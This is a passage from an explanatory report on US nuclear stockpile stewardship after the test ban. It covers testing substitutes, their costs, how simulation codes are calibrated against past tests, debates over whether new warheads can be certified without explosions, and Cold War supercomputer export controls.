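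NIF's record equals the energy of about 2 kilograms of TNT, slightly more than the 1.8 kilograms of nuclear yield that the United States had once wanted the treaty to permit. It was legal under the American reading because the Clinton administration had listed small fusion experiments among the permitted activities. The zero-yield standard therefore does not limit every release of nuclear energy in the same way. A cap on total energy released would have applied equally to NIF's record and a hydronuclear experiment.

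Sandia's Z machine sends an enormous pulse of electric current through a target, and the current's magnetic field crushes the target. Researchers use the machine to study fusion and the behavior of materials at extreme pressures. Sandia also runs a research reactor that exposes weapon components to intense radiation, which replaces part of the work on nuclear effects that militaries once did with explosions.

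None of these experiments reproduces how fusion fuel boosts fission in a weapon. Subcritical experiments use plutonium without a self-sustaining reaction, and NIF heats its fuel with lasers, so designers have to use their codes and old test records to calculate how fission and fusion interact.

### Paying for the substitutes

Stewardship cost $4.5 billion a year in 2000, but this covered much more than replacing nuclear tests. It also paid for inspecting and repairing weapons, and the plans included a factory for tritium. The Next Platform puts the computing programme at $67 billion over 15 years, but that is also about $4.5 billion a year, so the figure almost certainly covers all of stewardship. The government was meanwhile shrinking the rest of the weapons complex, from 29.1 million square feet of floor space in 1985 to a planned 6.4 million in 2005. Comparing total budgets before and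 after the moratorium would therefore be a poor way to measure the cost of the test ban.

Many of the early facilities ran over budget. In 2000 NIF was a $1.2 billion project, nearly two years late and more than $200 million over its budget. The newer equipment has also risen in cost and fallen behind schedule. In March 2023 NNSA expected to pay $2.5–2.6 billion for Scorpius, Zeus and the tunnels around them, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2023), a report from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. The latest estimate is about $3.3 billion. NNSA wanted both instruments by 2030, but now expects to finish the Scorpius project in 2033.

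These are the main projects with cost estimates in GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), which draws on the fiscal year 2026 budget request.

| Project | Purpose | Estimated cost | Expected completion (fiscal year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorpius | X-ray images of late implosion | $2.2 billion | 2033 |
| Nevada tunnels | Space and services for subcritical experiments | $876 million | 2030 |
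| Zeus test bed | Measuring reactivity in compressed plutonium | $233 million | 2030 |
| NIF upgrade | Higher fusion yields | $535 million–$1 billion | 2031–2035 |
| Los Alamos accelerator upgrade | Modernising a neutron research facility | $456 million–$1 billion | 2034 |
| New Sandia radiation facility | Replacing the reactor used to test components | $2–3.9 billion | 2038 |

Existing machines also need constant repair. NNSA estimates that keeping them going until about 2031 will cost another $302 million for NIF, which is nearly 20 years old, and $118 million for Z, which is nearly 30. Without that work, the risk of catastrophic failure rises. *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) reports that in February 2026 NIF was running under a temporary limit on its laser energy because of damage to its optics, even though it had recently achieved its two highest gains.

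NNSA's plan for the next 20 years contains 46 projects to repair, improve or build research facilities. The contractors who run the sites asked for an extra $1.2 billion a year for scientific staff alone. NNSA officials distrusted the figures, which were far higher than they had expected, and left them out of the plan. GAO found that the laboratories had interpreted the spending categories differently. Because the programme depends on its scientists as much as on its machines, GAO recommended that NNSA finish the analysis.

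The United States therefore has to keep paying for stewardship as a substitute for tests. Private companies may take on some of the cost. In August 2026 NNSA signed a cooperation agreement with Pacific Fusion, which is building a fusion research facility in Albuquerque, New Mexico.

### What outsiders could see

The government has never hidden the programme as a whole. Congress debates its budget, public rankings list its computers, and the laboratories announce record fusion yields. NNSA also announces subcritical experiments, and in November 2023 it let independent experts visit the room that houses Cygnus and question officials there.

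Outsiders learn much less about the results. They can't inspect the classified weapons codes or judge from El Capitan's speed how accurately its simulations predict an explosion. They also can't confirm from a distance that an experiment stayed below criticality. In June 2023 NNSA offered to let other countries use radiation detectors to observe its experiments if they opened their own experiments in return. A year later, according to Kimball, American officials had held no technical talks with Russia or China on the subject.

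Some of the planning has also been internal. NNSA's public blueprint of October 2024 included only 19 of its 46 planned research projects. GAO published details of all 46 in July 2026.

### What other nuclear powers built

The United States shared some of its approach with France. On the day Clinton announced his decision, a White House official told reporters that an existing programme of nuclear cooperation would help the French use some of the technology from stewardship. France later built the Laser Mégajoule near Bordeaux, which works on similar principles to NIF. Britain has a smaller laser, Orion, at its weapons laboratory in Aldermaston. Under a treaty signed in 2010, Britain and France also share an X-ray facility at Valduc in eastern France, so that neither has to pay for a complete set of facilities.

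Russia carries out subcritical experiments at its old Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya and has been building a large fusion laser at Sarov. China has a large laser, Shenguang-III, and remains active at its Lop Nur test site. China's LineShine is the world's fastest ranked computer, but it belongs to a national supercomputing centre, and its speed alone is not evidence that China uses it to design weapons.

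## How far does nuclear simulation rest on data from past tests?

El Capitan can solve the equations in a weapons code faster than any earlier American computer, but some of the numbers in those equations still come from past nuclear tests. Physicists have no complete theory of what happens inside a detonating weapon, so designers adjusted these numbers until the code agreed with a test. A state with few test results can write a similar code but has no good way to choose the numbers.

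### Fitting a code to a test

*How Archival Test Data Contribute to Certification* (Mortensen, Scott and Colgate, 2003) describes a nuclear test as a complex physics experiment. The test showed whether the device worked, and instruments recorded how quickly the chain reaction grew, what temperatures the material reached and how much energy it released. Designers then simulated the same device and compared the results with these measurements.

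Where a simulation disagreed with test data, designers could change an adjustable parameter, which weapons scientists call a knob. This is called tuning or calibration. A knob stands in for something the code does not describe properly. It differs from ordinary physical data, such as how far a metal compresses under pressure, which scientists can measure separately. In 2009 the laboratories used four knobs, according to the National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, which described them together as the largest gap in scientific understanding of a nuclear explosion.

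A calibrated code can match a test perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose an engineer wants to predict the braking distance of a car but doesn't know that it grows with the square of the speed. The engineer's code assumes instead that

distance = k × speed

In a test at 50 km/h the car stops in 15 metres, so the engineer sets k to 0.3, and the code reproduces the test exactly. At 55 km/h it predicts 16.5 metres when the car needs about 18, an error of 9 per cent. At 100 km/h it predicts 30 metres when the car needs 60. A second test at 100 km/h would expose the mistake. If the government banned braking tests after the first one, the engineer would have to guess how far to trust the code.

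According to the National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023), weapons designers could use early calibrated simulation codes to study small changes to a tested weapon, but not designs that differed significantly from anything they had tested. Forecasts of a large AI model's performance similarly depend on earlier, smaller training runs.

Even if nobody redesigns a weapon, it comes to differ from the version that was tested. Plutonium ages and metals corrode. When engineers rebuild a weapon, they try to copy the original, but suppliers no longer make some of the materials and factories have changed their methods. In *The ASC Program at Los Alamos*, an internal introduction to the laboratory's computing programme, Werner (2023) counted hundreds of "significant findings" in the arsenal since testing ended.

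Nobody has a reliable formula for how much a weapon can change from what was tested before simulations of it become unreliable, so in practice experienced designers decide. In 2009 the National Academies found no clear way to measure how close a new problem was to past experiments, and in 2023 Werner still listed the limits of complex simulations as an open question.

### Replacing the knobs with physics

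Stewardship scientists have tried to remove the dependence on past test data by measuring the underlying processes. If laboratory experiments show how a material behaves, a programmer can write that behaviour into the code instead of inferring it from the overall result of an explosion.

Even when this works, designers still need the old tests to check the new code. Mortensen and colleagues expected the newer codes to be accepted only if they matched the measurements from past explosions. A test that was used to set a parameter is weak evidence that the parameter is right, so designers need some tests for fitting and others for checking. Failed tests are especially useful for checking. Better computers can also make the archive of old tests more valuable. In 1999, a three-dimensional simulation at Livermore revealed the cause of a failure that had puzzled designers for more than 20 years.

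Progress has been uneven. When the National Academies later reviewed the quality of the laboratories' science, code developers acknowledged that they could not yet reliably predict several key phenomena, including boosting, without calibrating the code to each problem. In one case, a more modern description of a material's behaviour made a simulation less accurate. Staff re-examined it in light of recent results and expected to improve the code. Without experiments for comparison, they might have accepted the new description simply because it was newer.

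Werner reported that the laboratories had closed many of the historic gaps and now used simulation to answer nearly all questions about weapon performance. The National Academies wrote in the same year that the codes used to design the current arsenal "continue to rely heavily on calibration with underground test data". Both accounts can be true, because a designer can answer a question entirely by simulation while using a code calibrated with test data. Werner also warned that the laboratories were moving further from the test data, partly because of new military requirements.

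### Comparing a margin with its uncertainty

In 2001 the three US laboratories began using a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties to decide whether a weapon will work without testing the whole weapon. Eardley (2005), a study for the JASON advisory group, connected the method directly to the testing moratorium, which prevents scientists from verifying performance by experiment.

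Designers divide the weapon's operation into stages, or gates, each of which must go well enough for the next to follow. For every gate, they estimate the minimum level needed (the threshold) and the lowest level they expect the weapon to reach. The difference is the margin, M. They then estimate the possible error in each figure and, in the simplest version, add the two errors to get the total uncertainty, U. The ratio M/U is a measure of confidence and should be well above 1.

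An invented example with a battery shows how it works. A motor needs at least 20 volts to start, and engineers expect the battery to supply 26, which gives a margin of 6 volts. Each figure could be off by 1 volt, so

M/U = 6 / (1 + 1) = 3

Ten years later the battery has weakened and should supply only 24 volts. The manufacturer has also changed a material, so the engineers can now estimate the battery's output only to within 2 volts. The ratio becomes

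M/U = 4 / (1 + 2) = 1.3

The motor should still start, but the engineers have much less room for error. They could run more tests to reduce U, or fit a stronger battery to increase M. A test ban makes it harder for weapons engineers to reduce U, so they have a reason to increase M. For example, they can replace the gas used for boosting more often. The National Academies noted that tracking the ratio over time can help them decide when to do so.

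Designers estimate the margin using codes calibrated to past nuclear tests, and they estimate the uncertainty largely by checking how well the codes reproduce those tests. But according to the National Academies, crews rarely tested devices close to the point of failure, so the records contain little data near that threshold.

The ratio can also look more exact than it is. In 2009 the laboratories had no common rule for whether U meant one standard deviation or two, and using two instead of one would turn a ratio of 3 into 1.5. U also leaves out any physical effect that nobody has thought of.

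The effect of uncertainty also depends on whether it applies to each weapon separately or to all of them at once. If sloppy manufacturing causes one weapon in ten to fail, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one of two will work. If designers are only 90 per cent sure of a physical value on which every copy depends, a second weapon does not improve the odds, because both will work or both will fail. A badly set knob would likewise affect every copy.

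The method therefore still depends on expert judgement, which designers could once check against explosions. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos when testing stopped, recalled in Discover's *Testing Nuclear Weapons is More Important Than Ever* that the laboratory's weapons designers were "extremely skeptical" that computer models could replace tests. The last American test was in 1992, 34 years ago, so the laboratories increasingly rely on people who have never checked their own predictions against an explosion.

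Testing had never given complete assurance either. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) explained that the United States monitored its weapons mainly by taking them apart. Every two years inspectors withdrew 22 warheads of each of the more numerous types. If a tenth of a type had a flaw, the chance that all 22 would be sound was

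0.9²² ≈ 0.10

so inspectors had about a 90 per cent chance of finding it. To get the same assurance from explosions for all eight designs then in service, the United States would have had to set off 176 weapons every two years, about four times its average rate of testing. In the last decade of testing it actually exploded about one weapon a year for this purpose.

The academy concluded that further tests would do little to help maintain existing weapons. It thought stewardship could maintain them but could not give designers comparable confidence in a new nuclear design, unless they returned to much simpler types. For a country with a large archive of test data, the offset share for maintenance could therefore be close to 1, because designers had collected most of what they needed from explosions before the ban.

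### Who has the data

The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015), the official American list, includes all 1,054 U.S. tests from July 1945 to September 1992 and excludes the two bombs dropped on Japan. Losey reports the same total. The other figures below are the usual public counts, which vary slightly because some states fired several devices at once.

| State | Nuclear tests | Period |
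|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,054, including 24 with Britain | 1945–1992 |
| Soviet Union | 715 | 1949–1990 |
| France | 210 | 1960–1996 |
| Britain | 45, including the 24 with the United States | 1952–1991 |
| China | 45 | 1964–1996 |
| North Korea | 6 | 2006–2017 |
| India | 3 | 1974–1998 |
| Pakistan | 2 | 1998 |

The United States has conducted about 23 times as many nuclear tests as China and more than 500 times as many as Pakistan. These ratios are only a rough guide to how much useful knowledge each country has. The National Academy of Sciences considered the tests of the last 25 years the most relevant to the current American arsenal, because they had better instruments and involved similar designs. Britain also knows more than its number of tests suggests, since it held more than half of them in Nevada and exchanges weapons information with the United States under a 1958 agreement.

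Faster computers can't make up for a very short test record. A straight line can be drawn through any two points, whether or not the real relationship is straight, so it takes a third point to show that the line is wrong. Each nuclear test yields many measurements, so a state with two tests has more than two points, but they all come from a narrow range of designs. Its scientists may be able to tune a code to match everything they have recorded and have little data left to check it against.

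The ban thus left the states that had tested most with a good substitute for testing and latecomers with a poorer one. India objected to this inequality. Latecomers can still measure materials, test components without a nuclear explosion and build simple weapons cautiously, but they have much less basis for trusting a simulation of a compact thermonuclear weapon. Their offset share is lower, even if they use the same equations and equally fast computers. A general return to testing would narrow this gap.

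### Testing before the ban

Governments knew for several years that a ban was probably coming, and some used the time to collect data. In June 1995, President Jacques Chirac announced that France would end a three-year moratorium and carry out up to eight final tests in the Pacific. He justified them partly as a way to gather the measurements French scientists needed before they could rely on simulation. France also wanted to qualify a new warhead for its submarines.

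France accepted a zero-yield treaty on 10 August 1995. It then carried out six tests between 5 September and 27 January 1996, amid protests across the Pacific. The French government could support a complete ban while it continued testing because the ban would not apply until its tests were finished.

China never joined the moratorium that the other recognised nuclear powers observed in the early 1990s. It carried out six tests after negotiations on the test ban treaty opened in January 1994, including one six days after Clinton announced his support for a zero-yield ban. The last took place on 29 July 1996, and China signed the treaty on 24 September, the day it opened for signature.

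China said little about the purpose of these tests. Outside analysts mostly connected them with smaller warheads for new missiles, though the measurements would have helped to calibrate simulation codes whatever the aim. China tested about 2.2 times a year during the negotiations, against an average of 1.4 over its whole programme. With so few tests, the increase is weak evidence that the coming treaty made China hurry. The evidence for France is stronger because Chirac openly described the French series as preparation for a future without tests.

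The United States had less need for a final test series because it already had a large archive of test data, although the Pentagon wanted hydronuclear benchmarks in 1994. Advance notice of the ban mainly helped states that already had weapons and test sites, because a state still working towards its first device could not build an archive in the remaining months.

France has dismantled its Pacific test site, so its weapon designers now have to calibrate and check their simulation codes against the results of 210 past explosions. They carried out the last six with simulation in mind.

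## Did the substitutes let weapons development continue?

Since those last tests, France has put into service a warhead that it never exploded, for an air-launched cruise missile. According to Mian's 2016 article *A step toward what?*, the French weapons complex calls it the first warhead in the world whose safety and reliability were demonstrated by simulation and laboratory experiments. Its designers deliberately chose a cautious design and had tried out the concept in the explosions of 1995–96. The warhead is therefore not clear proof that the laboratories found a way round the test ban treaty's preamble, which speaks of "ending the development of advanced new types of nuclear weapons". Much of the argument over the ban is about how far a weapon can depart from a tested one before it counts as new.

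### The case that the laboratories got round the ban

In August 1997 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the environmental group for which Cochran and Paine had written, published *End Run*, a critique of an Energy Department plan known as the Green Book. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Report Alleges US Nuclear Weapons Design Programme* (1997) quoted its main charge, that the department wanted accurate models of every stage of a thermonuclear explosion to free weapons design from "politically burdensome, easily-observable, nuclear-test-based empiricism". NRDC was accusing the department of seeking a substitute for testing that would also be harder for outsiders to observe.

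Matthew McKinzie, a co-author, told RFE/RL that the United States was not violating the letter of the treaty. McKinzie worried that the new computers and experiments might replace underground tests and even surpass them in some ways. The department denied that it was designing new weapons.

Issues in Science and Technology's *The Stockpile Stewardship Charade* (1999) inferred the programme's purpose from its $4.53 billion budget request, more than half of which was for design-related research, basic weapons physics and production. The laboratories had not considered explosive reliability tests of stockpiled weapons necessary even when they were legal, so the article questioned the need for an elaborate replacement unless the aim was to design new weapons. It also reported that the number of weapons calculations had grown 1,400-fold between 1992 and 1999.

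These figures measure effort, and a laboratory can do 1,400 times as much calculation without producing a design it would trust. The same article predicted that untested innovations would undermine confidence in the arsenal. If that was right, simulation did not fully replace testing.

The Western States Legal Foundation, a disarmament group in California, made the strongest version of the claim. Its *Smaller Bangs, But Still Testing the Bomb* says that testing never went away; "it just has been hidden from public view". The group's best example was the B61-11, an existing bomb modified to burrow into the ground before exploding. According to Civiak, Paine and colleagues (2009), it entered the stockpile in 1997 without an explosive test.

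Western States Legal Foundation's *The Stockpile Stewardship Program* also cited 1999 Senate testimony by Paul Robinson, then director of the Sandia laboratory. Robinson said the laboratories could not create completely new concepts without testing, but could turn previously tested designs into weapons with new military uses, such as a lower-yield weapon for a regional conflict. Twenty years later the United States did much the same thing when it deployed the W76-2, a low-yield version of an existing submarine warhead.

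### India's refusal

India had made this argument during the negotiations. It wanted the word "explosion" removed from the ban so that laboratory tests and computer simulation would also be illegal, according to Outlook India. Green Left's *India blamed, but US continues nuclear proliferation* quotes Ambassador Arundhati Ghose as saying that the emerging treaty reflected the "technological preferences of the nuclear weapons states".

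On 20 June 1996 Ghose told the Conference on Disarmament that India could not accept restraints on its own capability while other countries refused an obligation to eliminate their nuclear weapons. *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship's science diminish global security?* (Prager and Córdova Carrizales, 2026) quotes the statement as a reaction to unequal nuclear power. India therefore objected to both the legal substitutes and the lack of a commitment to disarm. Its representative repeated both objections at the UN that August, according to a United Nations (1996) press release. Banning simulation alone would probably not have won India's signature.

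RFE/RL (1996) reported that US Ambassador Stephen Ledogar called India "insincere" and said it opposed the treaty only to keep its nuclear option open. India's nuclear tests in May 1998 supported his view, but they did not refute India's technical complaint, which Robinson partly confirmed in 1999.

The 1998 tests are also evidence about the substitutes, because India, which had exploded only one device before then, chose to test rather than rely on laboratory work. India announced that one of the devices was thermonuclear, but K. Santhanam, a defence scientist who helped run the tests, said in 2009 that it had produced far less energy than planned. The Indian government disputed this. If Santhanam was right, relying on simulation alone could have left India trusting a faulty design. The tests also had a political purpose. Spaulding (2023) argued in *On The Future of Nuclear Testing in America*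 that India and Pakistan stopped after a brief series because they mainly wanted the world to see that they had the bomb.

### How sure must a state be that a new weapon works?

Mian argued that the CTBT might not significantly constrain weapons development in any state. A state building its first weapon can avoid testing by using a gun-type design, which fires one piece of enriched uranium into another. The United States dropped an untested one on Hiroshima, and South Africa later built six without exploding any. Better computers and instruments now allow states to build simple implosion weapons without a test too.

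For states that already have nuclear weapons, Mian relied mostly on their plans and statements. According to the official US analysis of the CTBT, the treaty does not prohibit new types of weapon. A 2015 law requires the American laboratories to keep practising every stage of warhead development, including prototypes and flight tests, without nuclear explosions. A Russian laboratory leader listed new types of warhead among current work. Pakistan exploded only six devices in 1998, but later announced short-range, low-yield weapons and built cruise missiles so slim that they probably need smaller warheads.

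Richard Garwin, a physicist who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb and who wrote the 1997 Arms Control Association article, made the opposing case. He ranked untested designs by how much confidence a new nuclear state could have in them. A gun-type uranium weapon was reasonably safe to rely on, a first-generation implosion weapon somewhat less so, and a boosted weapon more doubtful, while a two-stage thermonuclear weapon deserved very little confidence. Established nuclear powers could design and build new weapons within their range of experience, but without full confidence in them. Garwin therefore thought the United States was very unlikely to replace tested weapons with untested designs.

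Mian and Garwin were partly answering different questions. Mian asked what weapons states would be willing to develop and deploy, while Garwin asked how confident states could be that the weapons would work. Pakistan's new weapons fit both accounts, because Pakistan has announced them and nobody outside the country knows whether they would work.

The weapon's purpose determines which question matters more. Prager and Córdova Carrizales pointed out that no hostile state would gamble on American warheads failing. A doubtful warhead might therefore deter an enemy almost as well as a proven one, which supports Mian's view. A military that insists on high confidence before accepting a weapon will behave more as Garwin expected, and the American military has generally done so.

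The Clinton administration also expected the ban to prevent new types of weapons in practice, even if the treaty's text allowed them. White House adviser Robert Bell said in July 1996 that the United States was not looking for "technological alternatives to build new weapons types", according to the Arms Control Association's *Report Criticizes Stockpile Stewardship Program*. Bell accepted that the treaty would rule such weapons out.

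### What the United States did after 1992

The last newly designed American warhead, the W88 for submarine missiles, entered the stockpile in the late 1980s. Since then the United States has modified several older weapons, abandoned one replacement and started work on two more.

| Warhead | What is different | Outcome | Did the substitutes suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B61-11 | Existing bomb modified to penetrate the ground | In the stockpile since 1997 | Yes |
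| W76-2 | Lower yield than the tested warhead | Deployed in 2019 | Yes |
| Reliable Replacement Warhead | New design with larger safety margins | Cancelled in 2009 | Never fully tried, and partly distrusted |
| W87-1 | Variant of a tested warhead, with newly made plutonium cores | In development, with production planned for the early 2030s | Not yet known |
| W93 | New submarine warhead that draws on tested nuclear designs | In development, with production planned for the mid-2030s | Not yet known |

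"Yes" here means that the laboratories and the military accepted the weapon without a nuclear test. No one has detonated a B61-11 or a W76-2 to check whether it works as expected.

The Bush administration proposed the Reliable Replacement Warhead because it feared that ageing plutonium would make existing weapons less reliable. Cold War designers had made some warheads, such as the W76, as small, light and powerful as they could, and officials argued that this left them sensitive to small changes. A post-Cold War warhead could be heavier or less powerful, which would leave designers more room for error, and they would start from something they could trace back to a past test. Carnegie Endowment (2007) described the plan while Congress was considering it.

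The substitutes for testing worked so well on old weapons that the laboratories' own research weakened the argument for building a new one. In late 2006 Livermore and Los Alamos concluded that the plutonium cores in existing weapons would last more than 85 years, according to the Arms Control Association. The JASON scientists also advised in 2007 that designers had more work to do before they could certify the chosen design without a test. Congress stopped funding the warhead, and the Obama administration cancelled it in 2009. Distrust of simulation was part of the reason, but the project ended before anyone could learn whether simulation was good enough to certify the design.

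The W93 is a closer test of Garwin's prediction. NNSA plans to base its nuclear components on designs that the United States has already tested, and says the warhead will not need a new test explosion. Engineers are still developing it, so it shows that the laboratories are confident but does not yet show that they can succeed. Spaulding, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, observed in 2023 that stewardship had made the laboratories confident enough to use it for new designs as well as maintenance.

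Weapon designs have changed little so far, according to George Miller, a former director of Livermore. In *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (2025), he compared the weapons from earlier refurbishment programmes to a restored 1980s Chevrolet. The laboratories are only beginning to consider designs that differ in some details from tested ones, and these keep a similar size, weight and yield. Designers are also increasing the safety margins so that a final test would add less. The ban has therefore affected which weapons they design, even where it has not stopped them from designing new ones.

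### The case for testing again

Some critics think the substitutes are inadequate even for the weapons the United States already has. In September 2025 Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official, compared stewardship to putting an aircraft into service without ever flying it. He also called the annual certification of the arsenal "quasi-political" and argued that one year's spending on Livermore's NIF laser could pay for the tests the arsenal needed. He returned to the subject after the president's order, in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2026).

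Spring and Dodge had put the technical objection more precisely, quoting David Sharp, a chief scientist at Los Alamos, who argued that scientists can trust a simulation code only if it has a record of correct predictions. They can build that record for nuclear performance only by testing.

Miller replied that testing had never provided the kind of proof Schneider wanted. The United States almost never tested a weapon in the form the military would use. The codes have also improved, and can now match past tests of whole categories of warheads, often without much adjustment. Miller conceded that no single approach can yet reproduce every past test.

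Miller calculated that the 1985 testing budget would be about $1.65 billion today, roughly four times the annual cost of running NIF. Miller blamed slow warhead programmes on the factories, and cited a 1970s bomb design to show what a healthy organisation could do. After the design failed to perform as expected, the team designed, built and successfully tested a completely new version in about four months.

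Without tests, a laboratory also loses a quick way to check its ideas. Miller's team soon learned that its first idea was wrong and its second was right. By contrast, a 2013 British government review, cited by Mian, estimated that a new ballistic missile warhead would take 17 years, even starting from a well-understood concept. Much of that difference comes from factories, staffing and regulation rather than the ban.

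Miller helped create the programme, so he has an interest in it. But in March 1992 he told Congress that the country was not ready for much tighter test limits, and he changed his mind later, after seeing the results. He also defends simulation only within limits, writing that it is valid as long as changes stay well grounded in past tests and leave sufficient margins. He therefore answers Schneider on existing weapons, but does not answer Sharp's objection for a design unlike anything in the archive.

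The Trump administration has not clearly sided with Schneider either. Losey reported that, days after the October 2025 testing order, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests would involve parts of new nuclear weapons but no nuclear explosions.

### Maintaining, modifying and inventing

The substitutes have been most successful for maintaining old designs, where the offset share in the United States is close to 1. About three decades of annual assessments have not identified a need for an explosive test. But maintenance was also the purpose that needed testing least, so the ban took little away from it. Most maintenance work had never needed explosions, and Mian counted 890 American tests for weapon design and development, more than four-fifths of the total.

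For modifications to tested designs, the share of development that substitutes can sustain is high when the change is small and falls as the weapon moves further from its tested ancestor. The B61-11 and W76-2 suggest that the share is near 1 for changes to the casing or reductions in yield. The French cruise missile warhead suggests that a state can go somewhat further if it prepares with well-chosen tests. For the W87-1 and W93, a reasonable guess is well above one half, though development takes longer and the designs are more conservative.

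The substitutes appear to have let almost no development of new kinds of weapon continue. No state is known to have fielded a radically new type since 1996 without testing it. North Korea wanted a thermonuclear weapon and exploded what it said was one in 2017, despite the political consequences. *Resumed U.S. Nuclear Testing?*, from CISAC, a Stanford University research centre, warned that China could use renewed tests to develop lighter and more sophisticated warheads. China would gain little from such tests if its laboratories could already get the same results by simulation.

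The long gap in new American warheads is weaker evidence for this last estimate than it seems, because demand collapsed before testing ended. According to Scheber (2025), the warhead factories ran continuously from the 1940s until 1989. President George H. W. Bush cancelled a new short-range nuclear missile in September 1991 and ended production of new submarine warheads in January 1992. The last US test took place eight months later. CGSR's *From Stewardship to Transformation* (2025) noted that the government then rebuilt the weapons complex to look after old weapons, not to produce new ones at scale. In 2010 the Obama administration adopted a policy against developing new warheads.

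Even without a test ban, then, the United States would probably have designed few new weapons in the 1990s and 2000s. Nobody can say how few, partly because the ban itself may have reduced demand. A military is less likely to ask for a weapon that its laboratories say they cannot certify. Demand has been rising again since about 2018, when US policy began to give new designs higher priority. If the W93 warhead enters service without a nuclear test, that will be good evidence that simulation can support a substantial modification, but much weaker evidence that it can support an entirely new design. The W93's designers are deliberately staying close to what earlier tests covered.

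## Could other states be denied the computers for nuclear simulation?

A nuclear power can keep its test data secret, but the computers that run weapons codes are commercial products, and for decades a few American companies made the fastest ones. The US government could therefore try to stop other states from buying them. Its controls predated the test ban and also aimed to hinder code-breaking and conventional weapons design. Once testing stopped in the 1990s, the controls became a possible way to deny other states a main substitute for testing. Effective controls would have lowered the offset share abroad without changing it in the United States.

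### The Cray sale to India

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up a committee, CoCom, to keep Western technology from strengthening the Soviet bloc's armed forces. Until the mid-1980s American companies needed official approval to export almost any computer to a communist country. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the US government, found few Cold War cases in which a hostile state had secretly acquired and used a Western supercomputer. Such machines were easy to track because few existed, and the manufacturers sold them directly and sent their own engineers to install and service them. Japan became a serious rival supplier in the early 1980s, and in 1984 it agreed to coordinate its sales with Washington.

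India asked for a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. Negotiators were deadlocked for a year before reaching a tentative agreement on safeguards in December 1986, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. India wanted Cray Research's two-processor X-MP/24, but in October 1987 it settled for the single-processor X-MP/14 in a $20 million deal, the Los Angeles Times reported in *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. An Indian minister told parliament that the smaller machine met the country's needs (Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987)).

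The Cray went to India's weather service and remained under direct American security until 1994, according to Martin and Raghuram in *Fray over Cray*. The safeguards kept out even Indian aeronautical engineers. Cray officials cited Indian complaints about this as evidence that nobody was diverting the machine to weapons work (*delayed delivery obsoleted sn1205 before delivery* (2021)).

Indian scientists who could not use the Cray had a strong reason to build their own computers. The country's main nuclear research centre and a defence laboratory both did so. A state computing centre, C-DAC, developed the Param, which reached a peak of 1.5 billion operations per second in 1992 with 64 processors. India had no industry that could make such processors, so C-DAC used Western ones sold on the open market. By 1995 it had installed more than 30 Param systems, including some in Canada, Germany and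 Russia.

The American restrictions probably sped up this work but did not start it. Goodman and colleagues dated India's first multiprocessor computer to 1986, before the Cray agreement. They also reported that Indian developers disliked both the high price of foreign supercomputers and the conditions attached to them.

A blocked sale to the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore gives a rough measure of the delay. American limits forced Cray to abandon the sale in 1991, according to Business Standard. Washington lifted the restriction in 1993, after comparable computers were commercially available. IBM installed a supercomputer at the institute in 1994 and had made it about four times as fast by June 1997 (Wisconsin Project's *Made in America?*).

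### A speed limit that kept rising

In 1991 the United States and Japan stopped listing restricted computers by name and adopted a numerical limit. The unit was MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. For a single processor, officials multiplied the number of operations it could perform each second by an adjustment for the length of the numbers it handled:

rating = operations per second × (1/3 + bits/96)

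A processor that performs 300 million operations per second rates 300 MTOPS if the numbers are 64-bit and 200 if they are 32-bit. Further rules combined the ratings of several processors in one machine.

Manufacturers could calculate the rating from a computer's specifications, without running any programs. But the rating largely left out how quickly the machine moved data, which matters a great deal for weapons simulations. Experts whom the Pentagon convened in 1997 found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

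The larger difficulty was that ordinary computers kept getting faster. This table lists the main limits for countries such as China, India and Russia, except for some smaller steps in 1999 and early 2000.

| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | What ordinary machines could do |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Some workstations exceeded it by early 1993 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Widely sold multiprocessor machines reached 4,000–5,000 by mid-1995 |
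| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers | Goodman and colleagues expected 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Groups of linked computers had already reached about 70,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Some Pentagon officials thought by 2002 that linked computers could exceed 190,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | One company was selling a single server near this level in May 2002 |

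The limit rose almost a thousandfold in less than 11 years, doubling about once a year. Early in 1993 an employee of Silicon Graphics, whose computers had produced the effects for *Jurassic Park*, challenged President Clinton to raise the limit because the company's workstations now counted as supercomputers.

Goodman and colleagues tried to justify the limit better by looking for the fastest computer that the government could no longer realistically track, because any limit below that computer's speed would be useless. A computer was harder to track if it was small, sold by dealers, or one of thousands in use, and harder still if the owner could upgrade it without help. In 1994 a two-processor machine from Silicon Graphics cost $128,000, and a buyer could later add processors until it matched the 18-processor version, which cost $1.2 million.

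They also looked for important military uses that required more computing than this, since the limit made sense only if such uses existed. In mid-1995 they put the level of "uncontrollable" machines at 4,000–5,000 MTOPS. A group of military research uses began at about 7,000, and a group of operational uses, such as defence against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. That left a narrow range in which a limit could still work, but they expected uncontrollable machines to pass 7,500 MTOPS by 1997 and 16,000 before the end of the decade.

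A project could also need much less computing power than it seemed to. Lockheed designed the F-117A stealth aircraft on a 189-MTOPS mainframe, but its senior computing staff estimated that a 0.8-MTOPS machine would have been just enough. Better algorithms also reduced the computation needed for a given problem. A country with less computing power than the United States could therefore still do much of the same work.

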